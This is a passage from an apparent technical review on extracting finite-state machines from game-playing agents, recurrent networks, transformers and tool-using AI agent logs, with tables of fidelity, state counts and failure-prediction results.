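Holding out some rounds for testing can reveal that a machine is overfitted to chance events, but it misses most of the failures above because the held-out rounds come from the same kinds of game. When Romero and Rosokha paired eight common strategies in all 64 possible ways, they got only eight different sequences of moves. It is therefore much better to hold out whole partners, for example by fitting a machine to games with cooperative partners and testing it on games with hostile ones.

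Romero and Rosokha generated each partner's moves from two randomly drawn probabilities, the chance of repeating a C and the chance of repeating a D. They generated 100 such sequences and counted the rounds in which two strategies acted differently against them. About 60% of the strategies people had built matched none of 20 well-known strategies exactly. Even so, about 75% fell into groups whose typical member was tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat opening with D, grim trigger or always defect. Counting differences against a specified set of partners is a good way to report fidelity because readers know which histories the figure covers, although random partners will rarely reach a deeply hidden state.

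The score also needs a simple baseline, such as predicting that the agent will repeat its last move. The next table gives the percentage of moves that each of three rules predicted correctly in Huynh and colleagues' pool game. The "stop when settled" rule predicts that the agent will stop paying once further payments can't affect the result.

| Model | Repeat own move | Skip the last round | Stop when settled |
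|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78% | 81% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 89% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 85% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 88% | 94% | 87% |
| Grok 4.20 | 86% | 41% | 41% |

The 99% accuracy for Gemini is only one percentage point above the baseline of predicting that it repeats its last move. "Stop when settled" is more informative about Claude, although its accuracy there is only 86%. For Luna, the rule is less accurate than the baseline, even though it describes something Luna really does.

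A high score for "repeat own move" can be misleading, because the rule uses the agent's real last move every round. If it played a whole game by itself, it would repeat its first move every round. Researchers can check any fitted machine for this weakness by simulating whole games in which the machine responds to its own earlier moves, including trembles at the estimated rates. They can then compare the simulated games with real ones on cooperation in each round, payoffs and the time it takes to recover from a defection.

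Researchers should also report fidelity separately for each state. A machine that predicts 98 out of 100 moves correctly may have got all 95 right in its cooperating state but only three out of five in its punishing state. Its predictions in the punishing state would then be close to guesses, and five visits would provide too little data to improve them.

### When an omission is harmless

Leaving detail out of a machine is reasonable as long as the missing detail doesn't change the answer to the reader's question. Every summary leaves things out, and a machine that captured every quirk of an agent would be no easier to read than the log.

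Kim and colleagues describe two rules, one that cooperates only after mutual defection and one that cooperates after anything except mutual cooperation. When either plays a copy of itself, the pair alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so an observer can't tell the rules apart until one player makes a mistake. Always defect is the best memory-one reply to both, so a partner doesn't need to know which rule it faces to choose that reply. But anyone forecasting the partner's earnings does need to know, because with the usual payoffs always defect earns an average of 3 points a round against the first rule and 5 against the second.

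How much an omission matters depends on what the fitted machine is used for. Suppose the machine is tit-for-tat, but the agent plays tit-for-tat for 999 rounds and defects in the last. A partner who relies on the machine and always cooperates loses 3 points out of 3,000, but anyone who used it to certify that the agent never defects first would be wrong.

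## Does looking inside the network recover a better machine?

The methods described so far use only logs of play. If we have an agent's weights, we can also record the activity inside it while it plays, which might reveal states that its moves don't show. Researchers first tried this on recurrent neural networks, whose memory is a single list of numbers that the network updates at every step. A finite-state machine updates its state in much the same way, so we can group similar memories and treat each group as a state.

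### Machines from recurrent networks

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, did this for networks that played six Atari video games. Each network's memory held 32 numbers. The method has five steps:

1. Run the trained network and record its memory and its summary of the screen at every step. In part of each run, the network made random moves 30% of the time, so that the recordings would be more varied.
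2. Train two encoders, one for the memory and one for the screen. Each turns its input into a code whose entries can only be −1, 0 or 1, and a decoder rebuilds the input from the code.
3. Insert both into the network, so that everything it remembers or sees passes through a code. If the score drops, train the altered network to match the original's action probabilities.
4. Run the altered network again. Each memory code that occurs becomes a state and each screen code becomes an input, and the recorded transitions go into a table.
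5. Minimise the machine by merging states.

The method found the exact minimal machine in 11 of 12 runs on three small memory tasks with known solutions. The next table gives its results for the Atari games, where it used codes with 64 entries for memory and 100 for the screen.

| Game | Original network's score | States before minimising | States after | Machine's score, before and after minimising |
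|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 380 | 4 | 21 |
| Freeway | 21 | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| Bowling | 60 | 49 | 33 | 60 |
| Boxing | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 100 |
| Breakout | 773 | 1,898 | 8 | 423 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,495 | 8 | 1,335 |

Minimising the machine never changed the score. The losses in Breakout and Space Invaders came from the encoding, which reproduced some rare situations badly. In Breakout, for example, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board, and the machine never did.

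With other code sizes, the Pong machine shrank to three states, one for each action. The current screen alone determined the machine's next state, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the network played Pong without using its memory.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, later argued that minimising hides how such networks make decisions, because it merges states from quite different moments in a game. One of their machines for Pong had 383 states, none of which led to more than one next state, so it played a fixed sequence of moves whatever was on the screen. Minimising it produced a misleading three-state machine, in which the next state always depended on the screen.

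The likely reason is that the games were deterministic. With 383 states and 369 screen codes, the transition table has 141,327 entries, and playing the same game repeatedly fills in very few of them. The minimising algorithm can then merge any states that the recorded transitions don't distinguish. If the fiftieth move always occurs on the same screen, "go up on move 50" and "go up when this screen appears" fit the recording equally well. The same problem arises when two machines fit the same log of play, and access to the network's memory didn't solve it here because the recordings still covered only a narrow set of situations.

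Danesh and colleagues kept the full machine and simplified the drawing instead. They replaced each run of states without a branch by a single arrow labelled with its length, which left only the decision points, where the next state depends on the screen. A Bowling machine with 630 states had five decision points. They then removed branches one at a time, sending the machine down the most common branch, and kept each change that didn't lower the score by more than a set amount. In all seven Atari games, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score, including all 102 in one Space Invaders machine.

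The method was also informative for CartPole, a task with random starting positions in which the player balances a pole on a moving cart. The pruned machine had four states and two decision points, and it switched direction mainly according to how fast the pole was falling. The method was much less helpful for a simulated moon landing, where pruning only reduced the number of decision points from 195 to 184.

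This kind of pruning preserves an agent's score but can change its behaviour, which would be risky in a repeated game. Suppose a tit-for-tat agent meets partners who cooperate except for rare slips. Removing its response to defection would barely change its score, so pruning could turn it into "always cooperate".

### What counts as a state in a transformer?

A transformer has no memory vector that it updates from round to round. It processes the whole prompt, including the history of play, and the activations it can use grow in number with the length of the text. We therefore have to define its state by what the context implies for future moves, just as a strategy's continuations define the states of its smallest machine. This definition refers only to behaviour, so the network may or may not contain anything that corresponds to these states.

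Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, looked for states in the activity just before the network's output. They point out that a transformer computes this activity from the entire sequence, not from the previous state. Their method uses L\* and finds counterexamples with the help of the network's activity. The program divides the activity into regions, treats each region as a state, and compares the resulting machine with the one L\* proposes. A disagreement shows either that the proposal is wrong or that a region needs splitting. (*Automata Extraction from Transformers*, also from 2024, first builds a continuous-state imitation of the transformer and then applies L\* to that. It describes the resulting state transitions as more of a "simulation" than a true depiction.)

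The networks had one layer and classified sequences of zeros and ones according to seven simple rules. The method returned the correct machine in 19 of 21 runs, but a correct machine did not always describe the network. One rule was the even-or-odd count, whose machine has the same shape as win-stay-lose-shift. The method found that machine in two of three runs, although the networks had learned the rule only for short sequences. Averaged over the three runs, the extracted machine matched the network for the first 18 symbols. By the end of 100-symbol sequences, they agreed about half the time, which is no better than chance.

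The extracted machines also showed what networks had failed to learn. When Adriaensen and Maene trained networks only on valid sequences, some of the machines were correct except that they lacked the state for invalid sequences. An agent trained only with cooperative partners might similarly have no settled response to defection.

### Larger machines and a necessary control

Transformers can follow larger machines step by step if they write down the state as they go. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models to track systems with 60 states and 60 possible inputs, writing out the new state after each input. They could match 90% of the neurons in the last layer's feed-forward block to a particular state. Replacing the most recently written state with a wrong one cut the accuracy of the model's next answer to 1.7%,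 whereas changing earlier states had little effect, so the written text was serving as the memory. By contrast, Li and colleagues found no step-by-step updating in models that had to answer without writing anything down.

Even these models matched their machines reliably only up to about the length of their training sequences, which had at most 20 inputs. They got 99% of sequences right at length 20, 53% at length 23 and none at length 30.

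Some machines are harder for language models to follow than others. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts finite-state tasks into four levels. By its definitions, grim trigger belongs to the easiest level, where a value changes once and then stays fixed. Tit-for-tat belongs to the second, where new information overwrites old, and win-stay-lose-shift to the third, where the new value depends on the current one. Current Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on the first two levels, but their accuracy fell sharply on the third and fourth as the sequences got longer.

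A model that sees its own last move in the prompt can play win-stay-lose-shift without counting, but it would still have to count to follow the lenient–strict–punishing machine, which is also at the third level. If someone fitted that machine to a language model's play, we should check whether the model still follows it in long games.

The extracted states may also come from the input rather than from anything the network has learned. Abdullah X (2026) tested this in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, using two-layer transformers trained on sequences from a random process with four hidden states. X sorted the networks' activity into four groups, estimated how often one group followed another, and compared the result with the true transition probabilities. In the table, 0 would be a perfect match.

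| How clearly the symbols reveal the hidden state | Trained network | Untrained network | Random states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.359 |
| Partly | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.359 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.359 |

When the symbols revealed the state clearly, an untrained network gave almost the same transition table as a trained one. We should expect a similar problem in repeated games. The last round is in the prompt, so an agent's activity may well fall into groups for CC, CD, DC and DD even if the agent doesn't use a memory-one rule. Anyone who extracts a machine this way should repeat the procedure on an untrained network.

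In the hardest case, the method recovered nothing, even though all the trained networks predicted the next symbol almost as well as possible. So a network can predict a four-state process without having four distinct internal states. According to X, these results support no claim about state machines in frontier language models.

### Following a model's beliefs during a game

Researchers have tracked what language models playing repeated games seem to believe about their partners, but they have not extracted complete machines from the models. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026), a project led by Chaipat Tirapongprasert, studied a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that reasons in writing before each move. It played 250 prisoner's dilemma games of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five types of partner. The prompt showed the last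 ten rounds and gave a 70% chance of another round.

The researchers split the model's reasoning into sentences. After each sentence, they interrupted the model with two multiple-choice questions, one about which type of partner it faced and one about its next move. They recorded the probability the model gave to each option. The table shows the average probabilities before any reasoning and after all of it.

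| Partner | Partner identified, before | Partner identified, after | Probability of best move, before | Probability of best move, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defect | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

For every type of partner, changes in belief predicted later changes in the intended move better than the reverse. Beliefs also settled earlier than the intended move, which typically stopped changing 98% of the way through the reasoning. The belief typically stopped changing at 29% against a partner that always defected and at 88% against tit-for-tat.

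The model's improved moves are weaker evidence that it used these beliefs. Defecting is always the best reply to the first three partners, and reasoning made the model more likely to defect against every partner that can be compared in the table, including tit-for-tat. A model that simply came to favour defection as it reasoned would show much the same gains. The tit-for-tat games provide better evidence, because the model cooperated more in rounds where it had identified its partner.

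In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model ended on the wrong partner type, the right one had come up earlier. A high figure was easy to reach, because the researchers checked after every sentence, often dozens of times in a round, and the model already favoured tit-for-tat about half the time before it had done any reasoning.

Some of the wrong answers were also reasonable, because after ten rounds of mutual defection the prompt contains nothing to distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger or always defect. In the tit-for-tat games, the average probability of the right answer fell from 56% in the first ten rounds to 43% in the last ten, while the probability of defecting rose from 55% to 73%.

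Das and Dube also looked for ideas the model hadn't written down, using a method that translates internal activity into the words it makes more likely. In one round, "exploit" showed up 605 tokens before the model wrote it. In about 74% of rounds, words related to exploitation ranked among the top 20 candidates at some point in the reasoning but never appeared in the text. This suggests the written reasoning omits some ideas, though it doesn't show that those ideas affected the move.

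### Beliefs that hardly affect the move

To find out whether a belief affects a move, researchers have to change the belief and see whether the move changes. Sobotka and colleagues did this with open models that had to answer with a single letter, without written reasoning. They shifted the model's internal activity in the direction associated with a different belief about the partner. In about 70% of trials, this brought the model's choices closer to those it made when that belief was true, compared with 50% expected by chance.

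The models also made poor use of what they had represented. In about 95% of games, a player who chose the best reply to the belief decoded from the model's activity would have earned more than the model did. One reason was a bias towards whichever action was labelled "A". When the best reply was "A", the models often chose it with probability above 90%, but when it was "B", the probability was much lower and varied widely. A machine fitted to such a model's moves should include this bias, even though the bias has nothing to do with the partner.

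These results need not contradict the finding that belief leads action, because the models in the two studies worked under different conditions. A model that reasons in writing can read its own conclusions before it moves, and Sobotka and colleagues found that beliefs stated in the prompt influenced moves more strongly than internal ones. However, stating beliefs in the prompt did not reliably improve payoffs. GPT-5.4 mini made much better use of its stated beliefs in games with two actions, but again used them poorly in games with three.

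In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between the information a network contains and the information it uses. They tested 12 open models with up to 8 billion parameters on predicting sequences from processes with four hidden states. No single algorithm matched the models' predictions in all 75 settings. The researchers could decode some information from the early layers that had no effect on the output, because later computation bypassed it.

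### What this adds to a log

A model's internal activity can suggest what the states of a fitted machine should represent. A lookup table for the DeepSeek model would be unreadable, because there are about 1.4 million possible histories of up to ten rounds. A machine could be very small if the model's moves depended only on which of the five partner types it rated most likely. But its moves must depend on something besides identifying the partner correctly, because it usually failed to identify random partners and still gave the best move a probability of 87%.

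Some beliefs decoded from the model's activity add little to the log. For a partner that plays each action with a fixed probability, Sobotka and colleagues could estimate that probability almost as well from the history in the prompt as from the model's activity. But the same simple method did little better than chance at identifying the partner's type from the history, so the activity contained information that the method could not extract from the moves alone.

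Internal activity could also help us choose which off-path histories to test. Suppose an agent cooperates both after ten rounds of mutual cooperation and after a history with one early defection. If its estimates of the partner differ between the two, it may respond differently to the next defection. We can test this by prompting it with each history plus a defection and comparing its replies. This could require much less testing than trying every sequence of moves, although we might search for a state that doesn't exist if the activity differs in a way that doesn't affect the agent's play.

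We would still need to check the machine's transitions between states. X swapped a network's activity on one sequence for its activity on another. When the symbols revealed the hidden state clearly, swapping in activity from the same extracted state changed the output by 0.009 on average, compared with 0.236 for activity from a different state. We could run the same test on an agent, using pairs of histories that the fitted machine assigns to one state. But if the agent gets a fresh prompt with the real history before each move, the swap affects only one move. To test the effect on later moves, we would have to repeat the swap in later rounds or change the history.

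Both kinds of test on internal activity require access to the model's weights. For closed models such as GPT-5.2, only the developer and those it gives access can run these tests, and everyone else has to infer the machine from the moves.

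## Do these methods work on logs of agents that use software tools?

Many AI agents work by calling software tools and reading the results, for example to fix code, browse the web or answer customers. In 2026, several research groups fitted finite-state machines to logs of this kind. Researchers must first sort the messages, commands and outputs in a tool log into a finite set of symbols, whereas a game already comes with a list of moves. There is also often no second player, so the tools' outputs take the place of the partner's moves. Some methods mix these outputs with the agent's own actions.

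### Sorting messages into an alphabet

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built machines from twelve public sets of logs, covering tasks such as coding, web browsing and customer service. Their program labels each message with the name of the tool it calls, or else with an action tag or command. If a message has none of these, the label records its sender and content type. The resulting alphabets had 6 to 42 symbols. For SWE-agent, a system in which a language model fixes software bugs, the researchers first grouped 175 commands into seven categories.

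These choices limit what a machine can show. If every file change has the label "edit", no machine can show whether the agent treats test files differently from other code. In Cho and colleagues' method, each machine has one state per symbol plus a starting state, so their alphabets of 6 to 42 symbols produce machines with 7 to 43 states. The number of states therefore depends on the alphabet and doesn't measure how complicated an agent's behaviour is.

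### What replay fitness measures

Cho and colleagues judge a machine mainly by its replay fitness. They run the machine through each log, calculate the fraction of steps for which it has an arrow, and average that fraction over all the logs. On held-out test logs, the fitness was at least 0.997 for every dataset.

High replay fitness is much easier to achieve than accurate prediction, because a step counts even if the machine gives it a very low probability. A machine with one state, and an arrow from that state to itself for every symbol, would score 1 on any log that used only those symbols. One of the algorithms in the comparison, EDSM, produced this machine. On the SWE-agent logs, labelling messages only by sender gave two symbols and a fitness of 1.000, while a more informative alphabet of 18 symbols scored 0.999. We therefore can't use replay fitness to judge which alphabet is better.

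To check that their machines were not too permissive, Cho and colleagues shuffled the steps of real logs. At least 99.9% of the shuffled logs contained a step with no matching arrow in the machine. But this was an easy test for the SWE-agent logs, which average 87 steps. The agent and its tools usually take turns, so almost any shuffle would put two replies in a row. Deleting a single step was a harder test, and the machines detected between 61% and 98% of these deletions, depending on the dataset.

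### When the state is just the last action

Cho and colleagues' program builds a tree of the recorded sequences, as RPNI does, but then merges all nodes reached by the same symbol. The state is therefore just the last symbol.

When applied to the prisoner's dilemma, the method cannot represent some strategies that depend on earlier moves. If each symbol is the outcome of a whole round, such as CD, the machine has five states and amounts to a memory-one table. It can therefore represent grim trigger but not tit-for-two-tats, which depends on the last two rounds. If each player's move is a separate symbol, the method cannot represent grim trigger either, because the last symbol before the agent acts is the partner's move, and a C leads to the same state whether or not the partner has ever defected.

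Tool logs often have this second form. In the SWE-agent logs, half of all messages carry a single label for tool output. The machine is therefore almost always in the same state when the agent is about to act, regardless of what the agent did before or what the tool returned. The machine's top prediction was correct for 65.7% of all steps. If it predicted every tool output correctly, it predicted only about 31% of the agent's own actions correctly, while always guessing "edit" would have been correct for about 33%. We therefore learn almost nothing from the machine about how this agent chooses its next action.

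The method also can't represent counting. Suppose an agent always runs a failing test three times and then edits the code, and the log records only its actions. In the machine, a test leads to another test two thirds of the time and to an edit one third of the time. The machine predicts that 13% of unbroken sequences of tests will contain six or more, although the agent never runs more than three in a row.

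In real logs, earlier symbols do help predict the next symbol, even when the last one is known. Cho and colleagues measure uncertainty about the next symbol in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. For SWE-agent, this uncertainty is 2.16 bits with no history, 1.06 given the last symbol and 0.80 given the last two. Part of the drop from 1.06 to 0.80 may come from including the agent's own last action, which precedes the tool's reply.

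The table compares the number of states that three methods produced for four of the datasets.

| Logs | Merging by last symbol | Alergia | RPNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone apps | 7 | 24 | 21,255 (unfinished) |
| Web browsing | 25 | 149 | 382 |
| SWE-agent | 25 | 35 | 59,510 (unfinished) |
| Telecom customer service | 43 | 75 | 63,897 (unfinished) |

Alergia's replay fitness was about the same as the smaller machines'. Cho and colleagues count its extra states as a disadvantage, but Alergia keeps states separate when they tend to be followed by different things, so some of the extra states may represent real memory. The smaller machines were still better for predicting whether a run would fail, probably because each state had more data.

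The comparison with RPNI is less informative. These logs contain only positive examples, since an agent that takes one action might have taken another. With no negative examples to rule out a merge, RPNI should reduce everything to one state under the merging rule described earlier. Cho and colleagues' version instead merged very little, and on most datasets it had not finished when it reached a two-minute limit.

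### One machine for four language models

Three of the datasets come from tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and contain runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each dataset, Cho and colleagues built one machine from all four models' logs, and it replayed every model's runs with a fitness of 1.000. They conclude that behaviour depends less on the language model than on the harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools and instructions and returns the tools' results.

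Pooling the logs almost guarantees this result. Suppose one player always cooperates (C) and another always defects (D). The machine built from their pooled logs can start with either C or D, and then it repeats that move. It replays both players perfectly, although they never make the same move.

Building a machine from one model's logs and replaying another model's logs on it is a better test. The average fitness was 0.962 for the airline tasks, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom, so the models share most of their transitions. But many of these transitions involve no choice by the model, such as those from a tool call to the tool's reply or from a message to the customer's answer. Where the model does have a choice, its preferences appear in the transition probabilities, which replay fitness ignores. Two models could have identical transitions even if one checks the customer's order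 nine times out of ten and the other only one time in ten. The shared machine therefore describes mostly the tools and tasks, and little of how any one model decides.

### Merging states by what follows them

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to create the alphabet. The model first reads all the runs of a task and proposes categories for the agent's actions and the environment's replies. It then combines categories that mean the same thing. Finally, it labels the action and the reply at every step of each run. Alergia turns the labelled runs into a Markov chain with a probability on each arrow.

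Because Alergia compares what follows each state, the chain can have several states with the same label. For example, an agent might read a file, edit it, read it again and submit its work (leaving out the replies). Merging states by last action gives one "read" state, which leads to "edit" half the time and "submit" half the time. Alergia can keep two "read" states, one before the edit and one after it. These states are hidden in the sense that the label alone doesn't show which one the agent is in.

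Finding hidden states takes a lot of data. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used 20 runs per task, with at most 20 steps in each. One of their chains had 57 states, so each state had at most seven visits on average. With so few visits, Alergia can merge states that behave very differently. Alergia also never merges states with different labels, so many of the 57 states may exist only because their labels differ.

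The labels also make the agent's choices harder to see. If an agent always runs the tests after an edit and they pass 40% of the time, the chain splits 40–60 after the edit because of the test results, not because of any choice by the agent. The reply labels also include the language model's judgement of how useful each reply was, which the agent may not have shared. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mention IoAlergia, a variant that separates inputs from outputs, as a way to model the environment. With the tools' replies as inputs and the agent's actions as outputs, IoAlergia could instead learn a machine like those fitted to games.

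*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) adds a statistical check on whether logs support a fitted Markov chain, and the chains for all seven agent frameworks passed. But the check compares only how many steps runs take to finish, so a chain could pass and still be wrong about the steps themselves.

### Telling agents apart

Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, found that the model can usually be identified from logs, even among agents that share a harness. They sorted the tool calls in 143,209 coding runs into ten categories and summarised each agent (a particular combination of model, harness and settings) in eight numbers, such as the share of its actions spent reading files. They then split the code projects into two halves and tried to match each agent's numbers on one half to its numbers on the other. This worked 85.1% of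 the time with 111 agents, and 85.5% of the time with the 107 that used the same harness. Differences in which tasks the agents had worked on may have made the matching easier.

Badertdinov and Golubev also compared 60 pairs of agents that shared a harness and solved almost the same percentage of tasks. Every pair differed clearly on at least two of six measures, such as the number of actions and the amount of testing. Two sets of runs by the same agent differed clearly on at least two measures in only 6.4% of comparisons.

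In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) built the alphabet from the logs. The method starts with single actions and repeatedly turns the most common adjacent pair into a new symbol, up to a total of 192 symbols. A classifier based on these symbols identified the agent behind a run 85.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Oderinwale chose the alphabet size that grouped runs by agent most cleanly, so that size may not be the best for describing how an agent decides.

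Oderinwale also measured how much agents' behaviour differed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference averaged 0.518 between models of the same family and was 0.533 for one model in two harnesses. This suggests that the harness matters about as much as the choice of model within a family. But the harness figure comes from Claude 3.5 alone. One of the two harnesses also always follows a fixed 13-step procedure, so most harnesses may have a smaller effect.

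Researchers can also create situations that bring out the differences. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, gave coding agents three small tasks, each in two versions. In one task, the first test run worked normally in one version and returned a temporary error in the other. They recorded whether the agent tried again, looked for the cause or changed the code. They then compared each run with earlier runs by the same models in the same harness, and their accuracy in identifying which of 24 models had produced it was 91–99%. It was harder to recognise that a run came from a model with no earlier runs to compare, and accuracy was about 80% on a test that included such models.

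### Predicting failures and spotting unusual runs

Cho and colleagues also used their machines to predict whether a run would fail. They report AUROC, the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful run. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1. Their results ranged from 0.70 to 0.94, with the highest score on the telecom tasks.

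Replay fitness alone scored about 0.5. The useful features were how often a run visited each state, how improbable its steps were, how long its messages were and how often it encountered errors. Much of this can be measured without a finite-state machine. On the telecom tasks, a neural network scored 0.962 using only the run's length and simple statistics on its actions, and 0.969 using features based on the machine.

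When predictors trained on one model's runs were tested on another's, their average AUROC across the three customer-service datasets fell from 0.877 to 0.786. This is further evidence that the models behave differently, even though they share most of their transitions.

Cho and colleagues also tested an alarm that could stop a SWE-agent run early. About 86% of the runs it flagged went on to fail, but 84% of all runs failed anyway, so the alarm was barely better than flagging runs at random. A stricter rule flagged only the runs that looped most, and it caught 11% of the failures with no false alarms. This result supports using these machines to find runs stuck in a loop.

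### Why a new situation is different

A machine may have no arrow from "edit" to "submit" just because the agent rarely submits untested code, so an auditor can't conclude from the missing arrow that it never does. Cho and colleagues' program also deletes any transition that occurs only once in the logs, unless it is the only one leaving its state. If a transition occurs once in every thousand runs, there is a 52% chance that a machine built from 1,600 runs will leave it out.

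We also can't use these machines to predict what an agent would do with a tool it has never had, because the alphabet has no symbol for that tool. A new kind of reply can be even more misleading if we give it an existing label. For example, if a testing tool began to report success when the tests had failed, the machine would predict the agent's usual next step after a success, whether or not the agent would notice the error.

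Even a new harness with much the same functions can change what an agent does. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus 4.7 made 37% of its edits with the built-in editing tool in one harness and 92% in another. A machine fitted to logs from the first harness would have badly mispredicted how often the agent used that tool in the second.
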